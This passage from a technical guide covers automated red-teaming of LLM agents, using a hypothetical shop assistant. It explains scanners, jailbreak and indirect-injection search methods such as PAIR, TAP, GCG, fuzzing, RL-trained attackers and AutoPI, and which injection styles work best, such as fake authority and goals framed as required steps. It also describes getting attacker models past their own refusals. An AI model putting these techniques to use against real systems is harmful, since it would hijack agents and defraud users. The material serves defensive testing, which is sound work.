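On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo. It planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents, and promised to keep developing the open-source version. The purchase was still subject to customary closing conditions, so teams that care about ownership should check who owns Promptfoo now before adopting it.

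If the shop uses Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and a competitor's, OpenAI has an interest in the result because it owns the test. Without falsifying anything, it could put the best new attacks into Frontier first, or be slow to add attacks that work especially well on its own models. Nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI intends to do this, but a customer would find it hard to detect, because a scanner's log lists only the attacks it sent.

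Promptfoo's code is under the MIT licence, so anyone can inspect it, keep a copy and develop it separately. If an attack gets the shop's assistant to refund an undamaged kettle, the payment record proves the failure whether or not OpenAI owns the scanner. OpenAI also has more money to spend on new attacks than a small company would. But the licence doesn't oblige it to publish them, and the free version will gradually become less useful if it stops receiving new attacks.

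Switching to another well-known scanner may not solve the problem. Microsoft sells access to models, and Nvidia publishes models and hosts other companies'. Agent Breaker's default attacker is an OpenAI open-weight model that runs on Nvidia's service. Rubinlake's *Garak Evaluar* reports that Nvidia has promised to keep garak under its present open licence, but that doesn't make garak independent of Nvidia. A team that strictly requires independence could look at Giskard, or at Augustus, a scanner from the security company Praetorian that, like garak, is divided into probes, detectors, generators and buffs.

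For most teams, a scanner's ownership matters more when they compare vendors' models than when they look for bugs in their own application. Either way, the shop should keep its goals, canaries and record checks in its own files so that it can change scanners without starting over.

### What stock attacks do well, and how they age

A stock attack requires one call to the target. Nobody has to pay for an attacker LLM or write insults and fake instructions by hand, and a new employee can run the same scan as a security specialist. The attacks are also identical each time, which makes it easier to compare builds. Suppose the shop rewords its refund rule, and an override attack that never revealed the canary in five tries now reveals it in four of five. The new wording is the most likely cause. If the scanner wrote new attacks for each build, better attacks could also explain the change.

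This works only if the scanner stays the same too. Garak's maintainers warn that a target's scores will tend to fall over time because they keep adding and improving probes. Rubinlake counts three garak releases between May and September 2026. The shop should record the version it uses and keep using it for comparisons. When it upgrades, it can scan the current build with both versions to set a new baseline and see how much of the change in scores came from garak.

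Stock attacks become less effective over time because anyone can read them, including the people who train the models. Derczynski and colleagues encountered this problem when they built an attack generator from Anthropic's published red-teaming conversations. Developers had already used those conversations in safety training, so the target models had probably been trained to refuse the attacks. The generator drew toxic replies from OPT 6.7B, a Meta model that predates ChatGPT, 26.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-3.5 and 2.9% for GPT-4.

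Those figures are consistent with ageing but can't prove it, because the models differed in many other ways, and the newest, GPT-4, did worse than GPT-3.5. All of them are several generations old. The experiment does show how much a result depends on the target's training. An attack that has stopped working on one model may still work on another, so the shop should keep its old library and run it again if it switches to a cheaper model or trains its own.

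If no attack succeeds, the developers need a further check, because a strong assistant, an outdated attack library and a faulty connection can all produce the same clean report. They can run the same attacks on a weak model, or on a copy of the assistant without the rule that protects the canary. If some attacks succeed there, the connection and the detector are probably working. If none do, the clean report is very weak evidence that the real assistant resists these attacks.

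Even when the connection is sound, a published attack may fail only because its exact wording no longer works. Zhang and colleagues, for example, got failed OpenClaw skills working by rewriting them.

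## Using an LLM to write and refine attacks

The cheapest way to use an attacker LLM is in a single pass. The developers describe the application, the attacker LLM writes a batch of attacks, and the scanner sends them unrevised.

### Writing attacks from a description

Giskard uses two LLMs to write attacks. One writes requirements based on a description of the assistant, and the attacker LLM then writes messages that try to make the assistant break them. Brokman and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that organises workshops.

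The shop's description might say that the assistant answers customers, looks up orders, and refunds only goods that arrived damaged. From that, the first model might write a rule that the assistant must never discuss one customer's order with another. The attacker LLM could then write a message from someone who claims to be collecting a neighbour's parcel and asks what is in it. The developers might not have thought of that test themselves.

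The attacks can only be as good as the description. If it leaves out the refund tool, neither model is likely to write a refund test. The first model may also invent a rule that the shop doesn't have, and the report will then list violations of it. The developers should read the requirements before they pay for the attacks.

Tailored attacks aren't necessarily stronger than stock ones. When Brokman and colleagues ran four scanners against four models, the scanners that relied mainly on stock attacks reported higher success rates than those that relied on LLM-written attacks. The scanners had different goals and their detectors made many mistakes, so the comparison can't show which source is better. Still, the result isn't surprising, because a published attack has usually worked on some model already, whereas an attack that an LLM writes in a single pass is untested until the scan sends it.

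### Learning from the target's replies

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) adds trial and error. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which the attacker LLM writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the attack worked. If it didn't, PAIR adds the prompt, reply and verdict to the attacker LLM's conversation, and the attacker tries again. With each new prompt, it also writes a short assessment of how this version improves on the last. The attacker LLM's conversation includes every earlier attempt, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation.

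Chao and colleagues used PAIR to attempt jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests, sending at most 90 messages per request in 30 separate streams of up to three attempts each. PAIR succeeded on 88% of the requests against the small open model Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2, all of which are now old models.

Most successes came on the first or second attempt in a stream, so the researchers preferred many short streams to a few long ones. In a separate comparison on Vicuna, removing the example attacks from the attacker LLM's instructions reduced the success rate from 93% to 76%, while removing the written assessment reduced it to 87%. A team that sets up its own attacker LLM should therefore give it a few examples that suit the application.

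### Searching with a tree

Each PAIR stream continues from its last attempt, however well that attempt did. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which writes several variations at each step and continues only from the best. Its settings are the number of variations per branch (b), the number of branches it keeps (w), and the maximum number of rounds (d).

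```
branches = [goal with an empty history]

repeat up to d times:
    for each branch:
        attacker LLM writes b new attacks,
        using the goal and the branch's history

    discard attacks that no longer pursue the goal

    for each remaining attack:
        send it to the target and collect the response
        if the attack succeeded: report it and stop
        score the response from 1 to 10
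        add the attack, response and score to its history

    branches = the w attacks with the highest scores

report that the search found nothing
```

PAIR is the special case with one variation per branch and no discarding. In Mehrotra and colleagues' version, an attack succeeds when the judge gives it 10 out of 10. The shop can instead use the canary or the payment records to decide whether an attack succeeded, and use the judge's score only to choose branches.

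Suppose the shop's developers want an email that makes the assistant include PLUM-4471-HERON in the summary an employee asks for. They set b to 3 and w to 2. In the first round, the attacker LLM writes three emails. The first gives orders as a system administrator. The second resembles a supplier's form with a reference field for the assistant to fill in. The third asks for general advice on instructing an assistant, and the evaluator discards it because even a fully obedient reply wouldn't contain the canary. The assistant's summary of the first email describes it as suspicious and scores 1. Its summary of the second adds that the reference is probably in its private instructions and scores 5. Neither summary contains the canary, and the search keeps both branches.

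In the second round, the attacker LLM uses the earlier summaries to write three variations on each email. The administrator's orders become more urgent, and the assistant ignores them again. On the other branch, one variation goes off topic and asks about delivery times, so the evaluator discards it. Another makes the form look more like the shop's own paperwork, and the assistant fills in the reference with the canary. The string match confirms the leak, and the search stops with one working email and a record of the steps that led to it.

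Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP on 50 harmful requests, with four variations per branch, ten branches and ten rounds. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 94% of requests with an average of 16 messages to the target, compared with 78% and 40 messages for PAIR. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% of requests and PAIR on 24%, but TAP needed an average of 116 messages to PAIR's 55.

They also tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo with one feature removed at a time. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests. Without branching, success fell to 48%, even though they ran that version 40 times per request to make up for its smaller searches. Without the off-topic check, success fell less, to 72%, but the average number of messages rose from 22.5 to 55.4.

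### Mutating attacks that already exist

A team with a library of ageing stock attacks can also start from those. In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) illustrate why this works with a published jailbreak that succeeded on one version of ChatGPT but failed on the next. After they added text to the beginning, it succeeded on both.

Yu and colleagues' tool uses a method from fuzzing. It starts with a pool of seeds, handwritten jailbreaks with a slot for the harmful request. In each round it picks a seed, has an LLM alter it, inserts a request, and sends the result to the target. The tool adds the altered version to the pool if a judge finds that the attack worked, and discards it otherwise. The researchers report success rates above 90% on ChatGPT and Llama 2, even when every seed had failed at the start.

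The choice of seed matters because a few seeds work much better than the rest. One common rule gives each seed a score and picks the highest:

score = r + c × √(2 ln N ÷ (n + 1))

Here r is the seed's average reward so far, N is the number of rounds, n is the number of times the tool has picked this seed, and c is a constant that sets how strongly the tool favours rarely picked seeds. After 100 rounds with c = 1, a seed with an average reward of 0.5 and 49 picks scores 0.93. A seed with an average reward of 0.1 and four picks scores 1.46, so the tool picks it next. Yu and colleagues warn that the tool can still keep picking descendants of one early success under this rule, and they replaced it with a tree search designed to keep more variety.

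Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) adapted the approach to indirect injection in *AgentVigil*. An LLM shortens, expands or rephrases a seed, writes something in a similar style, or combines it with another seed. Small, cheap models do this well enough. Getting useful feedback is harder, because an attacker who hides text in an email often learns only whether the attack worked, and most attempts fail. AgentVigil therefore tests each new version on a set of scenarios and scores it by the share in which it succeeds, plus a bonus for succeeding in any where all earlier versions failed.

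AgentVigil reached a 71% success rate on AgentDojo against an agent running o3-mini, nearly double the rate of the benchmark's own attacks. Its success rate was still 65% on attacker goals that Wang and colleagues had left out of the search. In another demonstration, text in a customer review on a shopping site sent a web agent to an address the attacker chose. The shop would face the same risk if its assistant read product reviews.

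The LLM that mutates a seed receives the seed but not the target's reply, so it can't work out why an attack failed. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) partly addresses this with one of its mutations, which shows the LLM an original template beside a successful descendant and asks it to make the same kind of change to another template. This gives the LLM an example of what has worked, but still no information about why the latest attempt failed.

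A scanner that can see tool calls can use much richer feedback. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) list the tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal and measure how far through the list each attack gets the agent. In the shop, an email that made the assistant look up the undamaged kettle's order would rank above one that it ignored, even if neither produced a refund. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Zhu and Yang's method had a success rate of 77.1%, compared with 58.3% for the strongest automatic method they tested it against. Part of that gain may come from also using the measure to train the model that writes the attacks.

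### Attacks that take several messages

PAIR and TAP may revise an attack many times, but each version has to work as a single message to a target that has no record of the earlier ones. A real customer can send follow-up messages. In a multi-turn attack, the whole conversation stays in the target's context, and each new message can build on the target's earlier replies.

Crescendo, a method that Microsoft researchers published in 2024, starts with harmless questions and moves towards the goal in small steps, referring back to the target's own answers. For example, a customer might first ask the shop's assistant whether a dented box counts as damage. If the assistant says that it might, the customer can treat this as agreed two messages later, when he asks for a refund on a kettle that works. The request would probably fail as a first message, because the assistant wouldn't have conceded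 anything yet. Crescendo can therefore find cases in which the assistant follows its earlier answers over the refund rule.

Meta researchers introduced GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester) the same year. Its attacker LLM has descriptions of several known jailbreak techniques. Before each message, it reasons about the target's last reply and decides which technique to use or combine next. This makes GOAT suited to finding failures that appear only after a change of tactics. For example, an assistant may refuse a customer's direct order but comply when the same customer returns with a hypothetical question.

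According to Brokman and colleagues, in PyRIT's multi-turn mode an attacker LLM writes each message, and a judge decides after each reply whether the attack has succeeded and whether the conversation is worth continuing. The shop's developers should restore the test records between conversations but not between messages, since an attack may depend on an order note that the assistant wrote three messages earlier.

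These conversations are harder to reproduce than single messages. If the assistant answers the second message differently on a repeat run, the recorded third message may no longer make sense. The developers can replay the recorded messages first, then run the attacker LLM again with the same goal if the conversation goes differently. The extra work is easiest to justify for the chat window, where an attacker can send several messages. Zhu and Yang assume that an attacker who hides text in outside data gets only one chance to place it, a reasonable assumption for most hostile emails too.

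### How well the methods work on agents

Most of the results above come from jailbreaks, where the attacker only has to get the model to write something. To steal a refund, an attacker must make the agent call the right tool with the right order number. Hofer and colleagues tested how much harder that is by adapting TAP and another method, GCG, to indirect injection in AgentDojo.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) needs a copy of the model's weights. It surrounds the attacker's request with tokens that look like gibberish and picks a sentence that the model would start its reply with if it obeyed. It then uses gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would affect the output, to find token swaps that should make that sentence more likely. It tries a batch of swaps, keeps the best one, and repeats. Hofer and colleagues used 15 tokens on each side of the request and ran 800 steps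 with 256 candidates each, so one search considered about 200,000 versions.

They paired five everyday tasks with four attacker goals in each of AgentDojo's four environments, making 80 scenarios. For each scenario, they ran four separate searches and tried each resulting attack six times. They also searched for universal attacks, in which fixed text before and after the request has to work for many tasks and goals. Those searches used 18 training scenarios, none from the travel environment. GPT-5 wrote TAP's attacks.

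Hofer and colleagues tested attacks on GPT-5 and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. They couldn't run TAP on Gemma because they found no compatible chat template that supported tool calls. Gemma resisted GCG better than Qwen did, but it was also worse at the ordinary tasks, so some of its apparent security may have been due to lower capability.

| Method | Success rate on Qwen3-4B | Success rate on GPT-5 | Average time per search |
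|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, one scenario | 44.6% | 4.5% | 0.6 hours |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% | 2.4 hours |
| GCG, one scenario | 23.0% | Under 1%, with attacks from open models | 1.5 hours |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | Under 1%, with attacks from open models | 21.9 hours |

TAP did almost twice as well as GCG on Qwen without seeing the model's weights. GCG's gradients seem to have contributed very little. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's choices with random ones on two of the environments, the success rate was about 33%, compared with 25% for standard GCG. This doesn't prove that gradients are useless, because TAP could write up to 1,000 characters for a single scenario while GCG had 30 tokens. But a team that hosts its own model has little reason to start with GCG.

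GPT-5 had a far lower average attack success rate, 4.7%, but its weaknesses were spread across many scenarios. At least one universal TAP attack worked at least once in 24 of the 80 scenarios (30%). For TAP attacks written for a single scenario, the figure was about 14%, although the average success rate was nearly the same. A developer who saw only the average could easily assume that just a handful of scenarios were vulnerable.

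The attacks that worked on GPT-5 were also different. Fake system alerts and fake administrator orders often hijacked Qwen on the first try, but GPT-5 mostly ignored them and carried on with the user's task. It was more vulnerable to text that looked like part of the task, such as payment details in a bill it had been asked to pay, or a step that supposedly had to come before the user's request. A filter that looks for commanding language would miss this kind of text.

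GPT-5 often stopped to ask a clarifying question, and the attack failed because nobody answered. In the shop, a busy employee might answer yes. The developers should therefore list these questions separately from refusals and judge whether an employee would notice anything wrong with them.

When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the attacker LLM, the success rate of universal TAP fell from 45.2% to 10.7% against Qwen and from 4.7% to 0.4% against GPT-5. For attacks on a single scenario, the drop was smaller, from 44.6% to 36.6% against Qwen and from 4.5% to 2.8% against GPT-5. A scan report should name the attacker LLM, because a weak attacker may miss vulnerabilities that a stronger one would find.

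Attacks that GCG developed on a small model mostly failed on models from other companies. Hofer and colleagues tested seven other models in 20 scenarios, using attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B. Between 22% and 36% of attempts succeeded on the larger Qwen models, but fewer than 2% succeeded on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Universal attacks succeeded more often on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 7.7%.

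Attacks written in readable text may transfer between models better than gibberish does. Wang and colleagues' attacks had a 67% success rate on a Gemini model that they hadn't used in the search. In Mehrotra and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, 31 of the 45 prompts that Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) had found for GPT-4 also worked on GPT-4o, but only five worked on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama 2. A developer can save money by searching for attacks on a small open model first, but can't treat a failure to find any there as evidence about the model its customers use.

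### How a search can fail

A search can fail to find attacks because the attacker LLM won't write usable ones. Requests to write attacks resemble the harmful requests that models learn to refuse. Hofer and colleagues saw GPT-5-mini sometimes refuse outright, which broke the expected format and stalled the search. Other times it put a polite refusal where the attack should have been, or wrote a correctly formatted attack whose text warned the target not to trust it.

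They described the work to the attacker LLM as a defensive test in a sandbox and had the judge give refusals the lowest score. Empty attacks fell from 37% to 2%, but some of them became written refusals, which rose from 10% to 21%. The combined share therefore only halved, from about 47% to 23%. A bigger attacker LLM doesn't always produce better results. Chao and colleagues got worse results from GPT-3.5 than from two smaller open models, and suspected that its safety training and formatting mistakes were the cause. The shop's developers should count refusals and read some of the attacks before they trust a report that shows no vulnerabilities.

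Attacks can also drift away from the goal, as the email about delivery times did. Drifting attacks waste messages, and if the judge scores their replies highly, they can also push useful branches out of the search. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest this as one reason success fell when they removed the off-topic check. Hofer and colleagues found the check ineffective for injection and left it out, so the shop should try a few searches with and without it before paying for an extra model call on every attack.

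Long searches tend to produce near-duplicate attacks. Chao and colleagues found that performance dropped in streams of more than 50 attempts because the attacker LLM got stuck in a loop. Restarting with an empty history helps, and so does varying the instructions, though some instructions produce more useful attacks than others. When Chao and colleagues ran PAIR's role-play, logical-appeal and authority instructions separately on Vicuna, role-play alone produced 82 jailbreaks, compared with 88 for all three together.

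A search guided by a judge's score finds attacks that score well, even if they don't achieve the attacker's goal. Hofer and colleagues' judge scored the agent's first response, giving high scores for a first step or a stated intention. On Qwen, only 52.3% of the attacks it counted as successful went on to achieve the goal. In the shop, a search with such a judge could favor emails that make the assistant promise a refund it never issues. Checking the payment records would keep those emails from counting as successes, but the search would still have used its attempts on them. The developers can reduce this waste by including tool calls in the score, as Zhu and Yang do.

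Published averages often understate the number of messages needed per successful jailbreak because they leave out failed searches. Chao and colleagues report an average of 23.7 messages for GPT-4, but that covers only the 48 requests that succeeded. If each of the 52 failed searches used its full allowance of 90 messages, the average was about 121 messages per success. Failed searches raise the average more when the assistant is more secure. On Vicuna, where most searches succeeded, the same calculation raises the figure only from 10 to about 22.

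Each of those messages also needs a call to the attacker LLM and usually one to a judge, and an agent may call its own model several times before it finishes a task. Running one TAP search for each of the shop's 24 scenarios, one after another, would take about 14 hours at Hofer and colleagues' average of 0.6 hours per search. Universal searches are a better place to start. Four of them would take under ten hours, and on GPT-5 they broke about twice as many scenarios as single-scenario searches did. However, they never succeeded against GPT-5 in the travel environment, which Hofer and colleagues had left out of the training scenarios. The shop should therefore include order lookups, refunds and inbox summaries in the training set, and use single-scenario searches only for the refund tests that the universal attacks fail to break.

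## Finding different kinds of attack

A search that builds on successful attacks tends to keep finding similar ones. If an email that looks like a supplier's form gets the shop's assistant to reveal the canary, the next twenty successes may all be forms too. The attack success rate counts each one, but it doesn't show whether the developers have found twenty weaknesses or one.

### Counting techniques as well as successes

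A technique is a way of constructing the attack text, such as claiming authority or switching to another language, whatever the attacker's goal. Technique coverage is the share of a fixed list of techniques for which at least one attack succeeded:

technique coverage = techniques with at least one success ÷ techniques on the list

Suppose the shop runs two scanners on its 24 scenarios and labels each broken scenario with the technique that broke it, chosen from a list of six.

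| Technique | Scenarios broken by scanner A | Scenarios broken by scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 12 | 3 |
| False message boundary | 0 | 1 |
| Extra step before the user's task | 0 | 1 |
| Another language | 0 | 1 |
| Encoding | 0 | 0 |
| Fiction | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate (ASR@k) | 12 ÷ 24 = 50% | 6 ÷ 24 = 25% |
| Technique coverage | 1 ÷ 6 = 17% | 4 ÷ 6 = 67% |

The success rate is ASR@k, the share of scenarios that a scanner breaks at least once within k attempts. Scanner A's rate is twice scanner B's. But if the developers stop the assistant from obeying claims of authority, a repeat scan with scanner A may well find no vulnerabilities, even though the other three techniques that scanner B found still work.

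Coverage counts a technique that worked once by luck the same as one that worked fifty times. Low coverage may mean that the assistant resists most techniques or that the scanner never tried them, so the developers should record which techniques the scanner tried as well as which ones worked.

Even a flexible attacker can miss a technique that works. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind test of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model resisted attack in 60% of scenarios when an adaptive attacker had 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the testers restricted the attacker to false message boundaries.

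### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

PAIR and TAP start from scratch for each new goal, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) changes the attacker LLM itself, so what it learns in one scenario carries over to the next. The attacker LLM writes a group of attacks for a scenario, and each attack gets a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the successes and less likely to write text like the failures.

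If every attack in a group fails, there is no difference to learn from. The same is true if they all succeed. When each attack has a probability s of working, a group of K attacks contains both outcomes with probability

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With groups of ten, about 18% of groups are useful if the chance of success is 2%, but only 0.1% are useful if the chance is 0.01%.

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. They tried two existing methods: RL-Hammer, which trains against a weak and a strong target together, and PISmith, which gives extra weight to rare successes. Both ended with a 0% success rate against GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, the harder of the two to attack.

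They solved it by training one small attacker LLM, based on Qwen3-4B, against a series of increasingly robust targets. Before each stage, they checked whether the attacker already succeeded occasionally against the next target. After training on GPT-5-nano, the attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. After a further stage on Luna, 1.9% of its attempts on Terra worked, which was enough for training to continue. The final attacker broke 45.0% of scenarios on Terra within ten attempts and 93.8% on Luna. The scenarios came from AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks with planted attacks.

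An attacker trained first on an easy target may learn a method that rarely works on more robust models. When Yin and colleagues started with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano, the attack success rate on Luna after the next stage fell from 87.5% to 1.4%. In their printed example, the attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini had learned to cancel the user's task in capital letters. The successful attackers kept the user's task and added their own goal as a step to complete first. Yin and colleagues explain that robust models learn to reject text that openly contradicts the user, whereas an added step looks like part of serving the user's request.

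Training produces an attacker that a team can reuse. Without further training, the final attacker broke 47.3% of scenarios on GPT-6 Luna and 21.8% on Gemini 3.6 Flash, while AgentDyn's fixed attack broke none on either model. The trained attacker was less effective on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in its family, where it broke 7.3%.

Yin and colleagues don't report what the training cost, but they couldn't afford a stage against Sol. Damianakis and Psounis ran one stage against a model on their own machines and estimated that all three stages would take about 90,000 calls to the targets and 78 GPU-hours. Yin and colleagues' calls went to paid models, so they also had to pay the provider's fees.

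OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, learns by self-play, in which attackers and defenders train against each other. OpenAI has released neither the model nor its training recipe. It takes fewer resources to learn only a suffix for a fixed attack template, as Chen, Zhang and Tramèr do in *Learning to Inject* (2026). Their attacks succeeded 21.88% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model fine-tuned to resist injection, where template attacks failed outright.

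Rewarding an attacker only for success gives it no incentive to find a second trick once the first one works. According to Damianakis and Psounis, RL-Hammer tends to settle on one pattern, and GPT-Red converged on a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender.

### Strategy libraries and leaderboards

A team can also carry lessons from one scenario to the next without training a model. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduced PIMiner, which keeps these lessons in a library of written strategies. For each scenario, one LLM picks up to three relevant strategies, and an attacker LLM uses them to write an attack and revise it up to ten times. After the run, another LLM groups the successful attacks by what made them work, adds them to the library and notes where each strategy failed.

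The library starts empty, and Wang and colleagues filled it by running PIMiner on eight pairings of a benchmark and a model, with 20 scenarios in each. They then froze the library and tested it on new scenarios from IPI Arena, a benchmark of tool-use, coding and computer-use tasks. PIMiner succeeded in nine of 21 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only one against Claude Opus 4.5.

The library also helps other attackers. When Wang and colleagues gave it to PAIR, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks, PAIR's success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52%. The library is in plain language, unlike the weights of a trained attacker, so a developer can read it and see which tricks to worry about.

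Wang and colleagues put the out-of-pocket cost of building the library at about $20, but that covers only calls to the target models. They ran the other LLMs on a Claude subscription, and they estimate that this use was worth about another $127. They say that an RL method's roughly 10,000 training calls can cost more than $100 on a model such as GPT-5. For a team without a subscription, PIMiner's main saving would therefore come from not needing GPUs for training.

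PIMiner also narrows its search. It found seven strategies, but two supplied about 80% of the examples in the library. One presents the attacker's goal as a required step in a procedure, and the other fakes a new message from the user.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a method with no training or saved library. It keeps a leaderboard of attacks for one place where an attacker could put text, such as a hotel review. An LLM reads the leaderboard, works out why some attacks did better than others, and writes a new one. AutoDojo then tries the new attack on several user tasks that involve reading the same text and scores it by how many of them it hijacks. This suits the shop's email tests, because an outsider can't know what an employee will ask the assistant to do.

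Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to test defences. PIGuard, a filter trained to detect injections, blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against it 28.0% of the time. Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked much more often when the user left the agent to work out what to do from what it read. The shop should therefore test requests like "deal with this customer's email" as well as "summarise this email".

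### Three ways to get variety

An archive gives each kind of attack its own place. Rainbow Teaming, a jailbreak method from 2024, uses a grid with categories of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. It takes an attack from the grid, has an LLM rewrite it to fit another cell, and keeps the new version if a judge finds it more effective than the attack already there. Because the judge compares attacks only within a cell, a strong attack that claims authority can't replace a weaker one written in another language. The shop could make a similar grid from its four goals that a program can check and the six techniques in the table above. The method will find variety only along the dimensions its designers chose.

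Another approach is to reward an attacker for novelty during training. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel and colleagues rewarded an attacker LLM for writing a series of attacks that were different as well as successful. On indirect injection, this made the attacks almost as varied as those from an LLM that was only prompted. Attackers without this training didn't produce more variety over a series of attempts, even when the prompt asked for it.

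The usefulness of a novelty reward depends on how it measures the difference between attacks. RL-Hammer's developers found that attackers could earn the reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text at the start. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google DeepMind's red-teaming system for Gemini 4 therefore rewards new ways of manipulating the model instead of new wordings.

The third way is to work through a published taxonomy and try everything on it, as AutoPI does.

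### How AutoPI searches

Damianakis and Psounis designed AutoPI around PIAtlas, their own taxonomy of prompt injections, which has six classes divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. One class, structural spoofing, covers text with a faked source. Others cover obfuscation, social engineering, fictional scenarios and attempts to dictate the form of the reply.

AutoPI can begin with a fixed attack, called the seed. On AgentDojo, the seed is the benchmark's own template, which presents the attacker's goal as an important note to act on before the user's task. If the seed fails, AutoPI explores different sub-techniques. For each one, an attacker LLM receives a definition and usually an example, then writes one short line suited to the scenario. In the shop, one email might contain a fake error message and the next might give the attacker's instruction in French.

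In the exploit phase, AutoPI returns to the lines that failed. A judge reviews the agent's actions and gives a reason for each failure, for instance that the agent ignored the line as data or flagged it as out of place. The attacker LLM writes up to three new versions using the same sub-technique. Its input also includes the surrounding document, so it can match each new version to the text. AutoPI makes at most 529 attempts per scenario (the seed, 132 lines and three rewrites of each line), and by default it stops at the first success.

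Damianakis and Psounis also tested a version that skips the taxonomy and rewrites the seed up to 600 times.

### Coverage and success rate compared

On AgentDojo, AutoPI was compared with PIMiner, AutoDojo and the attacker from Climbing the Hill. One target was Qwen3.6-35B, a self-hosted open model, tested on up to 949 scenarios. The other was Claude Haiku 5.5, tested on a sample of 97.

An attempt by PIMiner takes far more computing than one by AutoPI, so giving each method the same number of attempts would have been unfair. On Qwen, Damianakis and Psounis gave each method as much computing as the full AutoPI run used, including any training. This allowed about 32 attempts per scenario with PIMiner and 41 with Climbing the Hill. AutoDojo used about three times its share. Its success rates cover only three of AgentDojo's four environments because it doesn't support the workspace tasks.

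| Attacker | Techniques that worked on Qwen, of 34 | ASR on Qwen | ASR on Qwen without workspace tasks | Techniques that worked on Haiku, of 34 | ASR on Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 5 | 10.4% | 24.6% | 5 | 4.1% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% | 81.7% | 4 | 5.2% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 84.1% | 96.9% | 7 | 5.2% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | Not run | 62.2% | 1 | 7.0% without workspace tasks |
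| AutoPI, full | 31 | 42.9% | 73.6% | 9 | 6.2% |
| AutoPI, seed rewrites only | 20 | 68.2% | 86.9% | 5 | 6.2% |

Only the Qwen success rates were measured at equal cost across methods. The technique counts and all the Haiku results come from separate comparisons in which each method ran for as long as the researchers could afford.

On Qwen, Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the full AutoPI search, but more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. Only AutoPI succeeded with encoding, fiction or a change of language. It also missed three techniques that worked for other attackers, so its count of 31 working techniques is too low. Within AutoPI, rewriting the seed likewise broke more scenarios than the sweep but used 11 fewer techniques.

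The Haiku results are much weaker evidence. AutoPI's success rate is 20% to 50% higher than the other adaptive attackers', according to the paper's abstract, but that is a difference of one or two scenarios. AutoPI broke six of the 97 scenarios, and the fixed template had already broken four of those. One text can combine several techniques, and the template accounts for five of AutoPI's nine. The other four came from two successful attacks. AutoDojo's four successes all used the same text, which simply stated the attacker's goal.

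The Haiku results also show that a trained attacker transfers unevenly between models. Damianakis and Psounis used the attacker released by Yin and colleagues, which had done well on several models it had not encountered in training. On Haiku, it succeeded in five scenarios, one more than the template.

### Whether the scoring favours AutoPI

AutoPI uses PIAtlas to write its attacks, and the comparison uses the same list to count techniques, so AutoPI could easily score well without being more varied in any other sense. Damianakis and Psounis ran several checks for this.

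First, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful attack from its text alone, without seeing which technique AutoPI had meant to use. It labelled each attack three times, and on Qwen a technique counted if at least two of the three labels agreed. The labels included the intended technique for 78% of the scenarios that the sweep broke.

They also compared the attackers at equal numbers of successes, since an attacker with more successes has more chances to use a new technique. With 98 successes each on Qwen, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. This reduced AutoPI's lead over PIMiner from nine techniques to 2.5.

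The last check measured variety with embedding models instead of the taxonomy. These models convert texts into points that lie close together when the texts are similar, so the average distance between attacks is a rough measure of variety. AutoPI and PIMiner were about equal with one model, and PIMiner led with another. AutoPI came first with both models when the researchers left out scenarios that the fixed template could break.

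On IPI Arena, both PIMiner and Climbing the Hill showed more techniques than AutoPI in equal samples of eight successful attacks. This is partly because PIMiner combines about five techniques in each attack, while AutoPI uses fewer than two. The checks support the claim that a sweep finds kinds of attack that the other methods miss, but they don't establish how large its advantage is. Nobody has repeated the comparison with someone else's taxonomy.

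### What a small team can run

GPT-Red is unavailable, and few small teams could justify 90,000 calls to train their own attacker. The released Climbing the Hill attacker is a realistic option because it is already trained and has only about four billion parameters. PIMiner suits a team with a Claude subscription. AutoDojo works only with AgentDojo and benchmarks built on it, so the shop would first have to rebuild its assistant in that form.

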